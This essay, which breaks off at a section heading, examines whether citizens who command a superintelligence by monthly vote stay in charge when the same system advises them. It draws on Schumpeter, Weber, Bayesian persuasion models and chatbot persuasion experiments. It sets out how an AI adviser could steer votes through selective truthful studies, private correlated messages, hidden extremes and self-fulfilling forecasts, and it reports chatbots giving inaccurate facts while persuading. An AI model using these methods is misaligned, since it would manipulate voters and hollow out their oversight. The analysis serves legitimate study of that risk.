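# A superintelligence that shapes the public preferences it is commanded to follow

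## What does it mean for citizens to command a superintelligence that also advises them?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. If people ever build one, somebody will have to direct it, and one democratic option is for citizens to do so by voting. Under this arrangement, called popular command, the system must carry out whatever they decide. But citizens need information to vote sensibly, and the best-informed source available would be the system itself. Its answers would then influence the votes it has to obey.

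Rigged vote counts and disobedient machines are serious problems, but solving them would not settle who is in charge. Even if officials counted every vote honestly and the system did exactly what the majority chose, its advice might have partly shaped how citizens voted.

Suppose a country's ten million voters decide each month what the system must do. This month they are choosing whether to spend a public surplus on flood defences or on research into ageing. Few of them have studied either, and nearly all ask the system about the choice before they vote. The system then builds the defences or funds the research.

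Even a small influence on voters can change the result. Suppose that everybody votes, and that without the system flood defences would have beaten ageing research by 5.1 million votes to 4.9 million. Ageing research wins if a little over 100,000 people change sides, about one voter in a hundred. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the chatbots of that year, which had so many users that even weak biases in their answers could shift the spread of political beliefs. The paper also mentions an idea more radical than a monthly ballot with human voters, in which every decision gets its own "election" and AI agents vote on people's behalf.

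### How the system reaches voters

The system's influence runs through three roles: informing people unasked, advising them on request, and answering their factual questions.

In this country, the system decides what goes into the morning news summary. In the week before the vote, it accurately reports to every voter that a northern river has reached its highest level in thirty years. People who had been thinking about their parents' health are now thinking about floods. The system could just as truthfully have led with a promising drug trial. Voters have no say in the selection and mostly do not notice it, because the summary does not show what it leaves out.

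Advice on request differs from a speech because only the person who asked for it sees it. Suppose a woman with two young children and a father who has dementia asks a superintelligence how someone in her position should vote. Any useful reply has to weigh her father's needs against the flood risk on her street, so it implies some view about which matters more. Ten million voters may get ten million different replies, and newspapers and opposing campaigns can't rebut them as they could a speech.

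Voters can seldom check the system's answers, even to factual questions such as how often the town has flooded, which seem the safest to ask because the answers are either right or wrong. A mistake in the system's estimate of flood risk also pushes everyone who asks in the same direction, whereas the mistakes of ten million people guessing separately would partly cancel out.

The boundaries between the roles are loose. A conversation that starts with a factual question, such as "How bad would a flood be?", can turn into a request for advice a few replies later. Distinguishing the roles is still useful because a rule can restrict one without restricting the others, as when a system refuses to recommend a vote but still chooses the morning's news.

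### Influence and steering

Influence means any difference the system makes to what citizens believe, want or vote for, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition is deliberately broad and does not imply a fault, since an adviser that made no difference to anyone's beliefs would be useless. If a voter learns from the system that her town floods every decade and votes for embankments as a result, it has influenced her by giving her information she asked for.

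Steering is narrower, covering only influence that the system chooses because of the effect it will have on the vote. In the river report example, one system publishes the report because people downstream need to know, while another publishes the same words because it predicts that they will move 200,000 votes towards flood defences. Voters react identically to both, but only the second system is steering. The difference is why it picked this report over the others, which voters can't tell from the text. A system can steer without lying or having a bad motive, and it may be right that embankments would save more lives. Manipulation is a further category, influence that is illegitimate because of how it works on a person. Accounts differ on what makes it illegitimate.

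The distinction between influence and steering helps in reading proposed rules for AI in public debate. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) sets out the principle that AI should improve how citizens reason and not influence what they conclude. If "influence" is read in the wide sense, this is hard to satisfy, because people who reason better will often conclude something different. The principle makes more sense as a rule against steering.

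### Endogenous preferences

Economists and political scientists often take people's preferences as given and ask how well a market or an election responds to them. Preferences are endogenous when the process or institution that is supposed to respond to them has also helped form them.

Political parties already seem to shape some of the public preferences they are elected to follow. Gerber and Jackson (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences and the Study of Institutions*, looked at American opinion on civil rights between 1956 and 1964 and on the Vietnam War between 1968 and 1972. In both periods, the link between party loyalty and opinion on the issue changed as the major parties significantly shifted their own positions. They read this as consistent with a model in which voters adapt their preferences, which would mean that parties influence voters as well as respond to them. The timing alone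 cannot rule out that some people instead kept their opinions and switched party.

The idea is older in economics. Bowles (1998) reviewed models and evidence that the way a society organises its economy shapes tastes, values and the framing of choices. In the main model of *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, people's attitudes to risk depend on how much market risk they have faced. Similarly, after twenty years behind good embankments, voters may worry less about floods, and a later vote to cut maintenance would partly result from the earlier vote to build.

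*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) concludes that when a system's operation influences people's preferences, satisfying the preferences they reveal shapes people rather than serving them. This is too strong as a general claim, since schools and political parties shape people and sometimes serve them too. It is more convincing when the same system repeatedly shapes preferences and satisfies them. A monthly vote means 120 votes in ten years, and voters come to each one with beliefs they picked up from the system before earlier votes. Eventually it becomes very hard to say what they would have wanted without the system. How far this would go is not yet known, and the paper describes the ability of current AI agents to reshape human preferences as poorly understood.

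### Schumpeter's manufactured will

The suspicion that the political process produces the public will it is supposed to follow is much older than AI. The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave a classic statement of it in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of his 1942 book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*. He criticized the eighteenth-century idea that the people hold definite, rational opinions on every public issue and elect representatives to carry them out. He argued that the people's will must exist before it can deserve respect. For that, each citizen would have to know what he wants, sift the facts and draw the right conclusions, all independently of pressure groups and propaganda.

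Schumpeter thought that people come fairly close to this in private life. They know their own trade and town, and long experience of buying shoes has taught them what they want from a pair. In his view, the will weakens as questions move further from daily experience, until national and international affairs feel like a fictitious world. He said citizens put less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge, where players suffer at once for their mistakes. The two options on the monthly ballot differ in how close they are to voters' experience. Voters who live beside the river know something about floods whatever the system tells them. Hardly anyone has experience of funding research into ageing, which may take decades to show results, so the system's advice would influence voters more on that option.

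Schumpeter argued that weak political will leaves room for groups "with an ax to grind" to fashion the popular will and, within wide limits, create it. These groups include candidates competing for votes, economic interests, idealists, and people who simply like staging political shows. He called the result a manufactured will. To the extent that this happens, he concluded, the people's will is a product of politics and does not drive it.

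The methods are those of advertising, such as repeated assertion, pleasant associations and silence about awkward facts. But advertising can't sell a bad cigarette for ever, because smokers find out that it is bad, whereas voters can rarely repeat a major decision to compare the results. Schumpeter did not expect facts to cure the problem either. He wrote that the information that reaches voters is almost always adulterated or selective, and that information that is correct but selective is "an attempt to lie by speaking the truth". A news summary that leads with the river to influence the vote would fit that description.

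Schumpeter supported his claim that the public will is largely manufactured with examples rather than measurements. He also leaned on the crowd psychology of Gustave Le Bon, while granting that critics had much to say about its narrow factual basis. He conceded that genuine wishes are also products of earlier influences, including propaganda, so it is difficult to separate a genuine will from a manufactured one. In a footnote he allowed that more referendums might show more clearly how far the public will can be manufactured, and a monthly vote would supply them.

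Schumpeter's pessimism about how informed voters are may also become outdated. It assumed that following politics takes effort that people have little reason to make. A lawyer who masters a brief reads the political news carelessly because nothing in his work depends on it. An adviser that answers in seconds, at whatever level the voter likes, greatly reduces that effort. Voters who use it might form more definite views than Schumpeter described, but they would depend on the adviser for the facts behind those views.

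In his next chapter Schumpeter abandoned the idea that the people decide issues. He redefined democracy as a method by which individuals win the power to decide through a competitive struggle for votes. In this account voters choose and remove leaders, and the manufactured will is an ordinary part of the process. Popular command instead returns the issues to the voters one by one, and it removes the competition, because nobody runs against the system for the job of adviser in the monthly vote.

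### One adviser that also carries out the result

The idea of a servant who knows more than the master is also old. In *Bureaucracy* (English translation 1968), the sociologist Max Weber described the political master as a "dilettante facing the expert" when dealing with trained officials. He thought this was true even when the master is the people, armed with referendums and the right to remove officials, and that bureaucracies increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. But he did not conclude that whoever is needed must rule, since slaves would then have held power in the economies that depended on their labour. According to Shaw (2013), in *Max Weber on Democracy*, Weber's claims about leadership and parties became the foundation for Schumpeter's theory.

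Recent writing on AI has mostly updated Schumpeter's half of the story. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs public support before it can enact a policy. School curricula, public broadcasting and patronage were slow, blunt ways to win that support. As AI makes persuasion cheap, the elite's main choice becomes how public preferences are distributed. The paper then adds a second elite with opposite aims.

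In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines a 2029 campaign in which an AI model drafts a harsh immigration initiative, organises the signatures and sends each voter a tailored message. Parties and human-rights groups campaign against the initiative, but it passes with 58 per cent, and no one tampers with the count. Altman calls this kind of popular will engineered, the work of millions of private manipulations. The scenario is hypothetical, so it is not evidence that such a campaign would succeed.

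When citizens command a superintelligence that is also their only adviser, it combines the roles of Weber's expert official and Schumpeter's opinion-makers. It knows more than anyone else and talks in private to nearly every voter, with no rival of similar ability to contradict it. It then carries out what voters decide and tells them how things turned out, so they learn about even bad policies through the system, whereas Schumpeter's smokers find out for themselves that a cigarette is bad.

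### Four questions

The arrangement raises four questions.

- Is influence avoidable? If every truthful answer about floods or ageing moves somebody, then a demand for no influence asks for the impossible, and any workable demand must concern the kind of influence or the amount.
- Can anyone tell it from manipulation? The river report reads the same whether or not the system is steering. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points to a difficulty on the citizens' side as well: across so large a gap in ability, people may be unable to judge whether they are getting equal treatment, even when they are.
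- Can rules contain it? A country might require neutrality on ballot questions, silence before a vote, or several advisers in place of one. Any such rule has to cope with the news summary and the factual answers as well as with open recommendations.
- Does command survive it? Suppose that ageing research wins, the system funds it, and ten years later the voters are pleased. Their pleasure does not prove that they decided. Schumpeter's own example was Napoleon's religious settlement of 1801 and 1802, which a military ruler imposed and which proved very popular, although he doubted that any democratic process could have reached it. A better test is whether the voters could have chosen the embankments when the system was aiming at the laboratories.

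## Can a truthful adviser avoid influencing a vote?

Suppose the system tells the ten million voters only the truth about flood defences and ageing research. It will still change some votes whatever it does, and if it prefers one of the options, it can often change many more.

### Why every answer influences somebody

Suppose a voter asks how likely her town is to flood. The system could tell her about the height of the banks, the past century's rainfall, the age of the pumps and much else, but she will read perhaps two hundred words. It has to choose which few facts to include, which to put first and how to word them.

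Each of those choices can affect her vote. If the yearly risk of a flood is 2.5 per cent, the system can give her that figure, or it can tell her that a baby born in the town today has an 87 per cent chance of seeing a flood before turning eighty. Both figures describe the same risk, provided that one year's weather doesn't affect the next, but the second sounds like a better reason to build an embankment. If the answer leaves out the cost of the embankment, she may favour building it even more. The next section covers experiments with chatbots that measure how much wording moves people.

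Refusing to answer can still influence a vote. If the system answers every question except those about the town's pumps, people will start to suspect that something is wrong with the pumps. Even if they don't, a voter with no other good source will know less when she votes than if the system had answered.

Whether silence counts as influence depends on what we compare it with. The natural comparison is the no-system baseline, meaning the views citizens would have come to hold if the system had not informed or advised them. A system that had always been silent would leave voters at that baseline. But if people have consulted the system for ten years, it can't return them to the baseline by going quiet, because by then they may have stopped reading the local paper, and the paper may have closed.

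### Does the influence favour a side?

The argument so far shows that the system makes some difference. It does not show that the difference favours one side, or that the favoured side has to be the one the system prefers.

The morning news summary can lead with either the river report or the promising drug trial. Suppose the defences would win by 5.1 million votes to 4.9 million without either story. The river report, shown to everybody, would move 200,000 votes towards the defences. The drug story would move 120,000 votes towards research, enough for research to win.

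The system could toss a coin for each voter to decide which story leads. Half of each effect remains, so 100,000 votes move towards the defences and 60,000 move away, a net gain of 40,000. The coin toss still influences the vote in favour of the defences, but it isn't steering, because the system did not choose it for its effect on the vote.

The system could also make the net effect zero. If it shows the river story to 37.5 per cent of voters and the drug story to the rest, 75,000 votes move each way and the totals stay the same, although 150,000 people vote differently. But to find that mix, it has to predict how many votes each story will move and choose the shares accordingly, which is the same calculation a system would make to steer the vote.

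An adviser therefore can't avoid influencing the vote, and its influence will often favour one side by accident. But this argument doesn't show that the influence must serve the adviser's own aims. That happens only if the adviser wants a particular result and chooses which true statements to make in order to get it. Economists have worked out how much an adviser can gain this way.

### An honest study that doubles the approval rate

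In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether someone who is not allowed to lie can change what a perfectly rational person does, even when that person knows what the speaker wants. In their example, a prosecutor must tell the judge everything his investigation finds, but he decides whom to question and which tests to run. The numbers in their example also fit the monthly ballot.

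Suppose that one of the two options, flood defences or research, would do more good, and that every voter thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is flood defences. Voters will approve the defences if their estimate reaches 50 per cent, and will otherwise fund the research. The system's goal is to get the defences approved. It may commission one study, and it must publish the result, whatever it is.

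If the study settles the whole question, voters learn which option is better and choose it. In a hundred ballots like this one, they approve the defences thirty times and are right in all hundred.

The system can get more approvals from a narrower study. Suppose it asks only whether the river would overtop its banks in a once-in-a-century storm. The answer is yes whenever defences are the better choice, but it is also yes in three out of seven cases where research is better, because the flood risk can be real even when the money is better spent elsewhere.

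In the thirty of the hundred ballots where defences are better, the answer is always yes. In the other seventy, it is yes thirty times and no forty times. Voters therefore hear yes in sixty ballots, and defences are better in half of those, so they put the chance that defences are better at 50 per cent and approve them. When voters hear no, they know that research is better and reject the defences. The defences win sixty ballots instead of thirty, although everything published is true and the voters know exactly how the system chose its study.

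The voters gain nothing from the study. They are right in seventy ballots, approving good defences in thirty and rejecting bad ones in forty. Without the study they would have rejected the defences every time and also been right seventy times. When they hear no, they do what they would have done anyway. When they hear yes, the two options look equally good to them, so switching gains them nothing on average.

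| What the system does | Ballots in which defences win | Ballots in which voters choose the better option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says nothing | 0 in 100 | 70 in 100 |
| Settles the whole question | 30 in 100 | 100 in 100 |
| Studies only the once-in-a-century storm | 60 in 100 | 70 in 100 |

Commissioning no study, as in the first row, is also a strategy. A system that preferred ageing research would choose it, since the voters already lean towards that research. Honest advisers with the same evidence and voters can therefore bring about approval rates of 0, 30 or 60 per cent, depending on what they want.

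No honest study can lead voters to approve in more than 60 per cent of cases. Rational voters' beliefs after the study must average out, over all its possible results, to the 30 per cent they started with. Voters approve only if their belief is at least 50 per cent. If they approved in more than 60 per cent of cases, their average belief would exceed 30 per cent even if their belief was zero in all the others. In general, the maximum is the starting belief divided by the belief needed for approval, here 0.3 divided by 0.5.

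Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that voters who hear yes, and are then exactly undecided, go the sender's way. This assumption matters little, because if voters had to be 51 per cent sure, a slightly different study would still win about 59 ballots in a hundred. A more serious worry in applying the result to a real adviser is that the sender has to commit to publishing what the study finds. But they show that the outcome is the same if the sender sees the finding privately and may conceal it, as long as voters can verify whatever it does publish. For senders with less power to commit, their figure is an upper limit.

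The most important assumption is that nobody else provides information. If a university published a full study of the two options, voters would learn which was better and the system's narrow question would stop working. A later section considers whether rival advisers would reliably do this. The example also assumes that "better" is a matter of fact, as guilt is for the judge. Whether a voter should give her father's care more weight than the flood risk on her street depends partly on what she values, which no study can settle.

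### Telling different voters different things

The example treats ten million people as one listener who hears one report. But the system talks to voters one at a time, which can give it far more power than a broadcaster has.

*Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters, which can be retold as a story about a flood. A village council is voting on a wall that will protect one of three streets, but the members don't know which. Two members live on each street. They gain half a point if the wall protects their own street and lose a full point if it protects another. The seventh member gains whichever street it protects. If everybody knew which street that was, three members would gain and four would lose, so the council would always vote against the wall.

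An adviser who knows which street the wall would protect can get it built every time. It privately recommends a yes vote to the three members who gain and to one of the other four, picked at random. The members know this rule. A member who gets the recommendation infers a two-thirds chance that the wall protects her street. She gains a half if it does and loses one if it doesn't, so her expected gain is zero and she has no reason to reject the advice. The wall passes by four votes to three.

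If the adviser had to say the same thing to everyone, it could never win the vote. The two members on a street vote yes only if they think the wall has at least a two-thirds chance of protecting them, and two streets can't both have a two-thirds chance. So the wall gets at most three votes, two from one street and one from the seventh member.

Honesty is a weaker standard here than it was in the river study. The adviser follows a rule that everyone knows, but in each vote it recommends the wall to one member it knows the wall will hurt. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on how one defines manipulation, which a later section discusses.

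### Large electorates with information of their own

Voters normally know something the adviser didn't tell them, and this ought to protect them. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a large electorate can be right nearly always even if each voter has only a weak clue, because the clues add up.

*Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, *Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) shows that this protection can fail completely. Its model has two policies and two possible states of the world. Some voters back the same policy regardless of the state. The others would all agree on the right policy if they knew the state, but they differ in how sure they need to be before they vote for it. Each voter has weak private evidence about the state. Without outside influence, a large electorate in this model almost certainly chooses the policy it would choose if everyone knew the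 state.

They then add a persuader who knows the state and sends voters extra messages. Public messages that leave any doubt about the state don't change the result, because the vote still combines the voters' own clues. Private messages that are independent of one another don't change it either. But if the messages are private and correlated, then for any result the persuader wants in each state, it can send messages that allow an equilibrium in which that result wins with a probability close to 1 when the electorate is large. An equilibrium is a pattern of voting in which no voter would do better by voting differently, given how the others vote. The persuader can even get the electorate to choose the worse policy in both states.

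The persuader nearly always tells every voter truthfully which option is better, "defences" or "research". On rare occasions it sends almost everyone a blank message and sends any remaining voters the wrong answer. Voters know this rule. A voter who hears "defences" reasons that her vote matters only if the others split evenly. If everybody had heard "defences", the result would be lopsided, so an even split would mean that this is one of the rare occasions and that her message is wrong. She therefore votes for research. Everyone else reasons the same way, so when all the messages are true, as they nearly always are, the majority votes for the worse option.

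The persuader needs to know very little. Within the model's assumptions, the same messages work whatever voters believed beforehand, whatever clues they have, and however their preferences are spread. The persuader doesn't need to know what majority the voting rule requires, unless that majority is so lopsided that the committed voters settle the result. In a large electorate, even a small chance that the persuader is bound to its own rule is enough. The electorate needn't be huge. In one numerical example, a persuader gets its chosen policy through a committee of 11 with 93 per cent probability.

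The theorem establishes only that a manipulated equilibrium exists. Heese and Lauermann prove that the same messages also allow another equilibrium, in which the electorate votes as if fully informed. Theory alone does not determine which of the two would occur. They argue for the manipulated one because it survives small changes in how people expect others to vote, while the fully informed one does not.

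It is also hard to imagine people voting against an almost always true message because of what it would mean in a tie. In Heese and Lauermann's construction, the chance of a rare occasion shrinks as the electorate grows, and with ten million voters it is about one election in five million. They partly answer this objection with a simulated election of 199 voters, in which 40 per cent take no account of ties and the persuader still almost always wins. The other 60 per cent still have to consider what the message would mean in a tie, though.

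The result is more convincing as a warning about prediction. An outsider who knows what clues the voters had, but not what else they heard in private, can't rule out any outcome of the vote. Under popular command, most voters would get their information from private conversations with the system.

In *Social Media and Democracy*, Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022) assume that voters don't reason about ties. Each votes for whichever option they think is more likely to be better, and the persuader is a social media platform whose algorithm selects and orders what each user sees. To apply this to the ballot, suppose the two options are equally likely to be better, each voter has a hunch that is right 55 per cent of the time, and the system wants the defences to win. If defences are better, it tells 53 per cent of voters "defences" and 47 per cent "research". If research is better, it tells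 57 per cent "research" and 43 per cent "defences".

A voter ends up favouring research only if both her hunch and her message point to it. Every other voter thinks the defences are more likely to be better. Voters whose hunch and message disagree put that chance at only 50.2 per cent, but they still vote for the defences. Research therefore gets about 21 per cent of the vote when the defences are better and 31 per cent when research is better, so the defences always win. Yet the system sends "research" slightly more often than "defences", so an auditor who counted its messages would conclude that it leaned towards research.

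The platform can no longer force the result this way once voters' own information is right more than about 71 per cent of the time, because too few of the voters whose hunches point the other way will change their minds. Voters' independent knowledge is therefore valuable even when it is far from perfect. As in the previous model, some messages are false if voters take them at face value. The platform is honest only in that voters know how often its messages are wrong, as with a test that has a published error rate.

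### What an adviser would leave out in public

Even if the law forced the system to make all its statements in public, it could still persuade voters who have no information of their own about the question, as may be true of ageing research. Sun, Schram and Sloof (2022), in *Public Persuasion in Elections*, model a referendum on a reform of uncertain quality, in which each voter has a private standard that the reform must meet. Under fairly broad conditions, the adviser's best policy in a large electorate is a form of censorship. The adviser reveals the exact quality when it is middling, and otherwise says only that it is above some upper limit or below some lower one.

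A simplified case shows how an adviser can sway a vote by hiding the extremes. Suppose that the advantage of defences over research lies anywhere between −10 and 10 with equal probability, and that voters approve the defences if they expect an advantage of at least 5. With full disclosure, they approve a quarter of the time. If the system says only "above zero" whenever the advantage is positive, voters work out that it averages 5, and they approve half the time. The excellent cases raise the average enough that voters also approve the mediocre ones. An adviser that dislikes weak reforms can use the lower limit in the same way, grouping the weak with the terrible so that voters reject both.

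Sun and colleagues also find that full disclosure is generally not the best policy, even for an adviser that cares only about voters' total welfare. This is because majority voting doesn't take into account how much each person gains or loses. Suppose the defences would save the homes of two million people by the river and cost the other eight million a little each. A fully informed majority might vote them down, and a well-meaning adviser could do more good by withholding part of the truth. But an adviser that does this replaces the majority's judgement with its own, which is hard to reconcile with popular command.

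### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Voters will also ask the system who is going to win. A forecast can change the vote even if the system recommends nothing, because some people like to join the winning side and others rally to the underdog. To forecast accurately, the system has to account for this effect.

As Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecast can influence an event and still come true.

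The core of the argument is short. Suppose the system announces that a share *p* of voters will choose the defences, and that after hearing this a share *R(p)* actually does. The forecast comes true if *R(p)* equals *p*. When the system announces 0 per cent, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and when it announces 100 per cent, the result can't be higher. If *R(p)* changes without jumps as *p* rises, then somewhere in between the forecast and the result must coincide. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. (Strictly speaking, votes come in whole numbers and so always jump, but with ten million voters the jumps are tiny.)

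For example, suppose that 51 per cent would choose the defences if the system published no forecast, and that each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 per cent adds 0.2 points to that share. If the system forecasts 51 per cent, the result is 51.2 per cent, so the forecast is slightly wrong. Only a forecast of 51.25 per cent comes true. Publishing that accurate forecast raises the vote for the defences by 0.25 points, or 25,000 votes if 10 million people vote.

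Simon's argument guarantees at least one accurate forecast, but there may be several. Suppose four million people will vote for the defences whatever happens and four million for research. The other two million think either project will fail without broad support, so they vote for the defences if the forecast gives them a majority, and for research otherwise. With no forecast, they would follow their own leanings, and the defences would win by 5.1 million votes to 4.9 million.

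If the system announces that the defences will get 60 per cent, the two million vote for them and the defences get exactly 60 per cent. If it announces 40 per cent, the two million vote for research and the defences get exactly 40 per cent. These are the only two forecasts that come true. The defences would get 51 per cent if the system kept quiet, but if it announces 51 per cent, they get 60. A system asked for an accurate forecast therefore has to choose between 60 and 40, and its choice decides the vote.

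The adviser could be more candid and tell voters that either option will win if enough people expect it to. That statement is true and leaves the decision with the voters, but it doesn't predict which option will win. A system ordered to give accurate forecasts would therefore have a reason not to make it.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't fix this. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each come true if published. A standard scoring rule for accuracy gives an expected score of 0.82 for both 10 and 90 per cent, but only 0.52 for 60 per cent. Among these three, an AI that cared only about its score would avoid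 60 per cent, but it would have no preference between 10 per cent, where the bank probably survives, and 90 per cent, where it probably fails. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast almost never comes true exactly. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies such cases in machine learning. It calls a model's predictions performative if they change the data the model is trying to predict. A model is stable if no other model would predict better in the world its predictions have created. A stable model may not be the best one, because a different model would have created a different world and might have predicted better there. The best model may not be stable either, and according to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a stable model can be arbitrarily far from the best.

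Perdomo goes further than Simon, proving that a learning algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, from data alone, even if people's responses jump as the forecast changes. He also proves that such forecasts may be useless. For example, undecided voters might toss a coin when the system announces even odds, making the ballot a toss-up, while any confident forecast would come true. A system that announced even odds every month would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events it gave a 50 per cent chance happened half the time, but voters would learn nothing from it. The system could become more accurate only by making confident forecasts, each of which would decide the ballot.

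How much this matters depends on how many people hear the forecast. Hardt and colleagues (2022) introduced performative power, a measure of a firm's ability to change a population through an algorithmic system it runs. *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, an essay that applies their idea to human values, explains that a firm with little of this power can only learn from past behaviour, while a firm with a lot can also steer people towards behaviour that it finds easier to predict. A reader objects in a comment that much of the effect of today's recommendation algorithms is accidental, and that the more worrying case is a system whose training rewards it for changing people.

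A newspaper that reached one voter in a hundred would have almost none of this power. If it forecast 40 per cent for the defences, about 20,000 of the two million voters who follow forecasts would read it, and about 11,000 of those would switch from defences to research. The defences would still win with 50.9 per cent, so the forecast would be wrong. Only an adviser that nearly everyone consults can make that forecast come true.

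### What honesty guarantees

Honesty does limit persuasion. If voters start out 30 per cent sure of the defences, an honest adviser can get them approved in at most 60 ballots out of a hundred. If voters start out 1 per cent sure, the limit is two in a hundred, so an honest adviser can rarely get an outlandish proposal approved. The limit also holds over time for a single question. If rational voters start out 30 per cent sure, the chance that they will ever become 50 per cent sure is at most 60 per cent, however many honest studies the system publishes.

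The limit on persuasion resets with each new question, however. Suppose voters hold monthly ballots for ten years, and each time begin by giving the proposal a 30 per cent chance of being the better choice. Full disclosure would lead them to approve 36 of the 120 proposals. A system that chose its studies to win approval would get 72 approved, half of them mistakes. Voters who looked back would find nothing dishonest, because the system had led them to expect that a project they approved had an even chance of being the better choice, and half of the approved projects were.

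Honesty also protects individuals better than it protects electorates. A rational person deciding alone can't, on average, do worse with an honest adviser, because she can ignore its advice. In the model by Gradwohl and colleagues, each voter is right 55 per cent of the time before the system's messages and 55.1 per cent afterwards. But without the messages, the voters' mistakes are scattered, so the majority in a large electorate is nearly always right. With them, most voters choose the defences every time, so the majority is right only when defences are the better choice, which is half the time. No voter could discover this by checking how good the system's advice had been for her.

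## How much do AI systems move political opinions and votes today?

The models in the last section describe what an adviser could do to voters who reason in particular ways, but researchers have to measure how far real people move. In a typical experiment, people rate a policy or a candidate before and after exchanging a few written messages with a chatbot. A control group has a non-political chat or no chat at all, and researchers estimate the chatbot's effect by comparing the two groups.

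In most of these experiments, researchers tell the chatbot to win people over to one side, so the results show what deliberate persuasion could achieve. Citizens who command a superintelligence would presumably want it just to answer their questions, and there is less evidence about how much chatbots influence people when they do only that.

### Chatbots with a candidate to promote

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), the American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris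 moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The scale of candidate preference ran from 0 to 100, and someone can move four points along it without changing their vote.

Lin and colleagues therefore also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share choosing Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised the share choosing Trump by 1.4. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Canadians whose chatbot promoted Mark Carney were 8.4 points more likely to choose him than those whose chatbot promoted Pierre Poilievre, and the equivalent gap for Poilievre was 9.8 points. In Poland, the gaps were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. In the United States, they were only 3.1 for Harris and 2.2 for Trump, possibly because few Americans were still undecided about two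 such famous candidates.

The American chatbots also raised their own side's stated chance of voting, by 2.4 points among Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and by 2.6 points among Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump one. Neither chatbot significantly changed the other side's stated chance of voting. The effects in Canada and Poland were less consistent.

Even the American effect would be enough to decide the monthly ballot on flood defences and ageing research. If every voter had one such conversation just before voting, and the system argued for research, a rise of 2.1 points would add about 210,000 votes. That is roughly twice what research needs to win if all those votes come from flood defences. The effect might be too small if the conversations happened a month earlier. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that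 about a third of the effect lasted a month, which would leave about 70,000 votes.

These results are survey answers, not votes. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines which features make an AI model persuasive. In the largest set of experiments so far, nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. When the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved people's agreement with the position by 8.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

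Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their developer's later training were more than three points apart. The researchers also gave a small open model extra training, in which a second model picked the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which worries many commentators, added only 0.4 points.

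Filling the conversation with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested, moving people 10.6 points. Some methods that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. On average, each extra checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

The extra facts were often wrong. Across the experiments, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the accuracy of GPT-4o's claims fell from roughly 80 per cent to 60 per cent when it was instructed to supply facts. A plausible explanation is that a model pressed for more facts runs out of accurate ones. David Rand, who co-wrote both this study and the one on elections, told the magazine, "It's not like lies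 are more compelling than truth". In the election study, The Spokesman-Review reports, chatbots arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later, close to the one-third in the election study. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same kind of model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two American studies that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

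Newer models have also changed opinions more than conventional campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. Chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But people spent longer with the chatbots, since the video lasted under a minute and a typical chat ran to seven exchanges. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video, but the video estimate came from an earlier experiment.

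### AI against champion debaters

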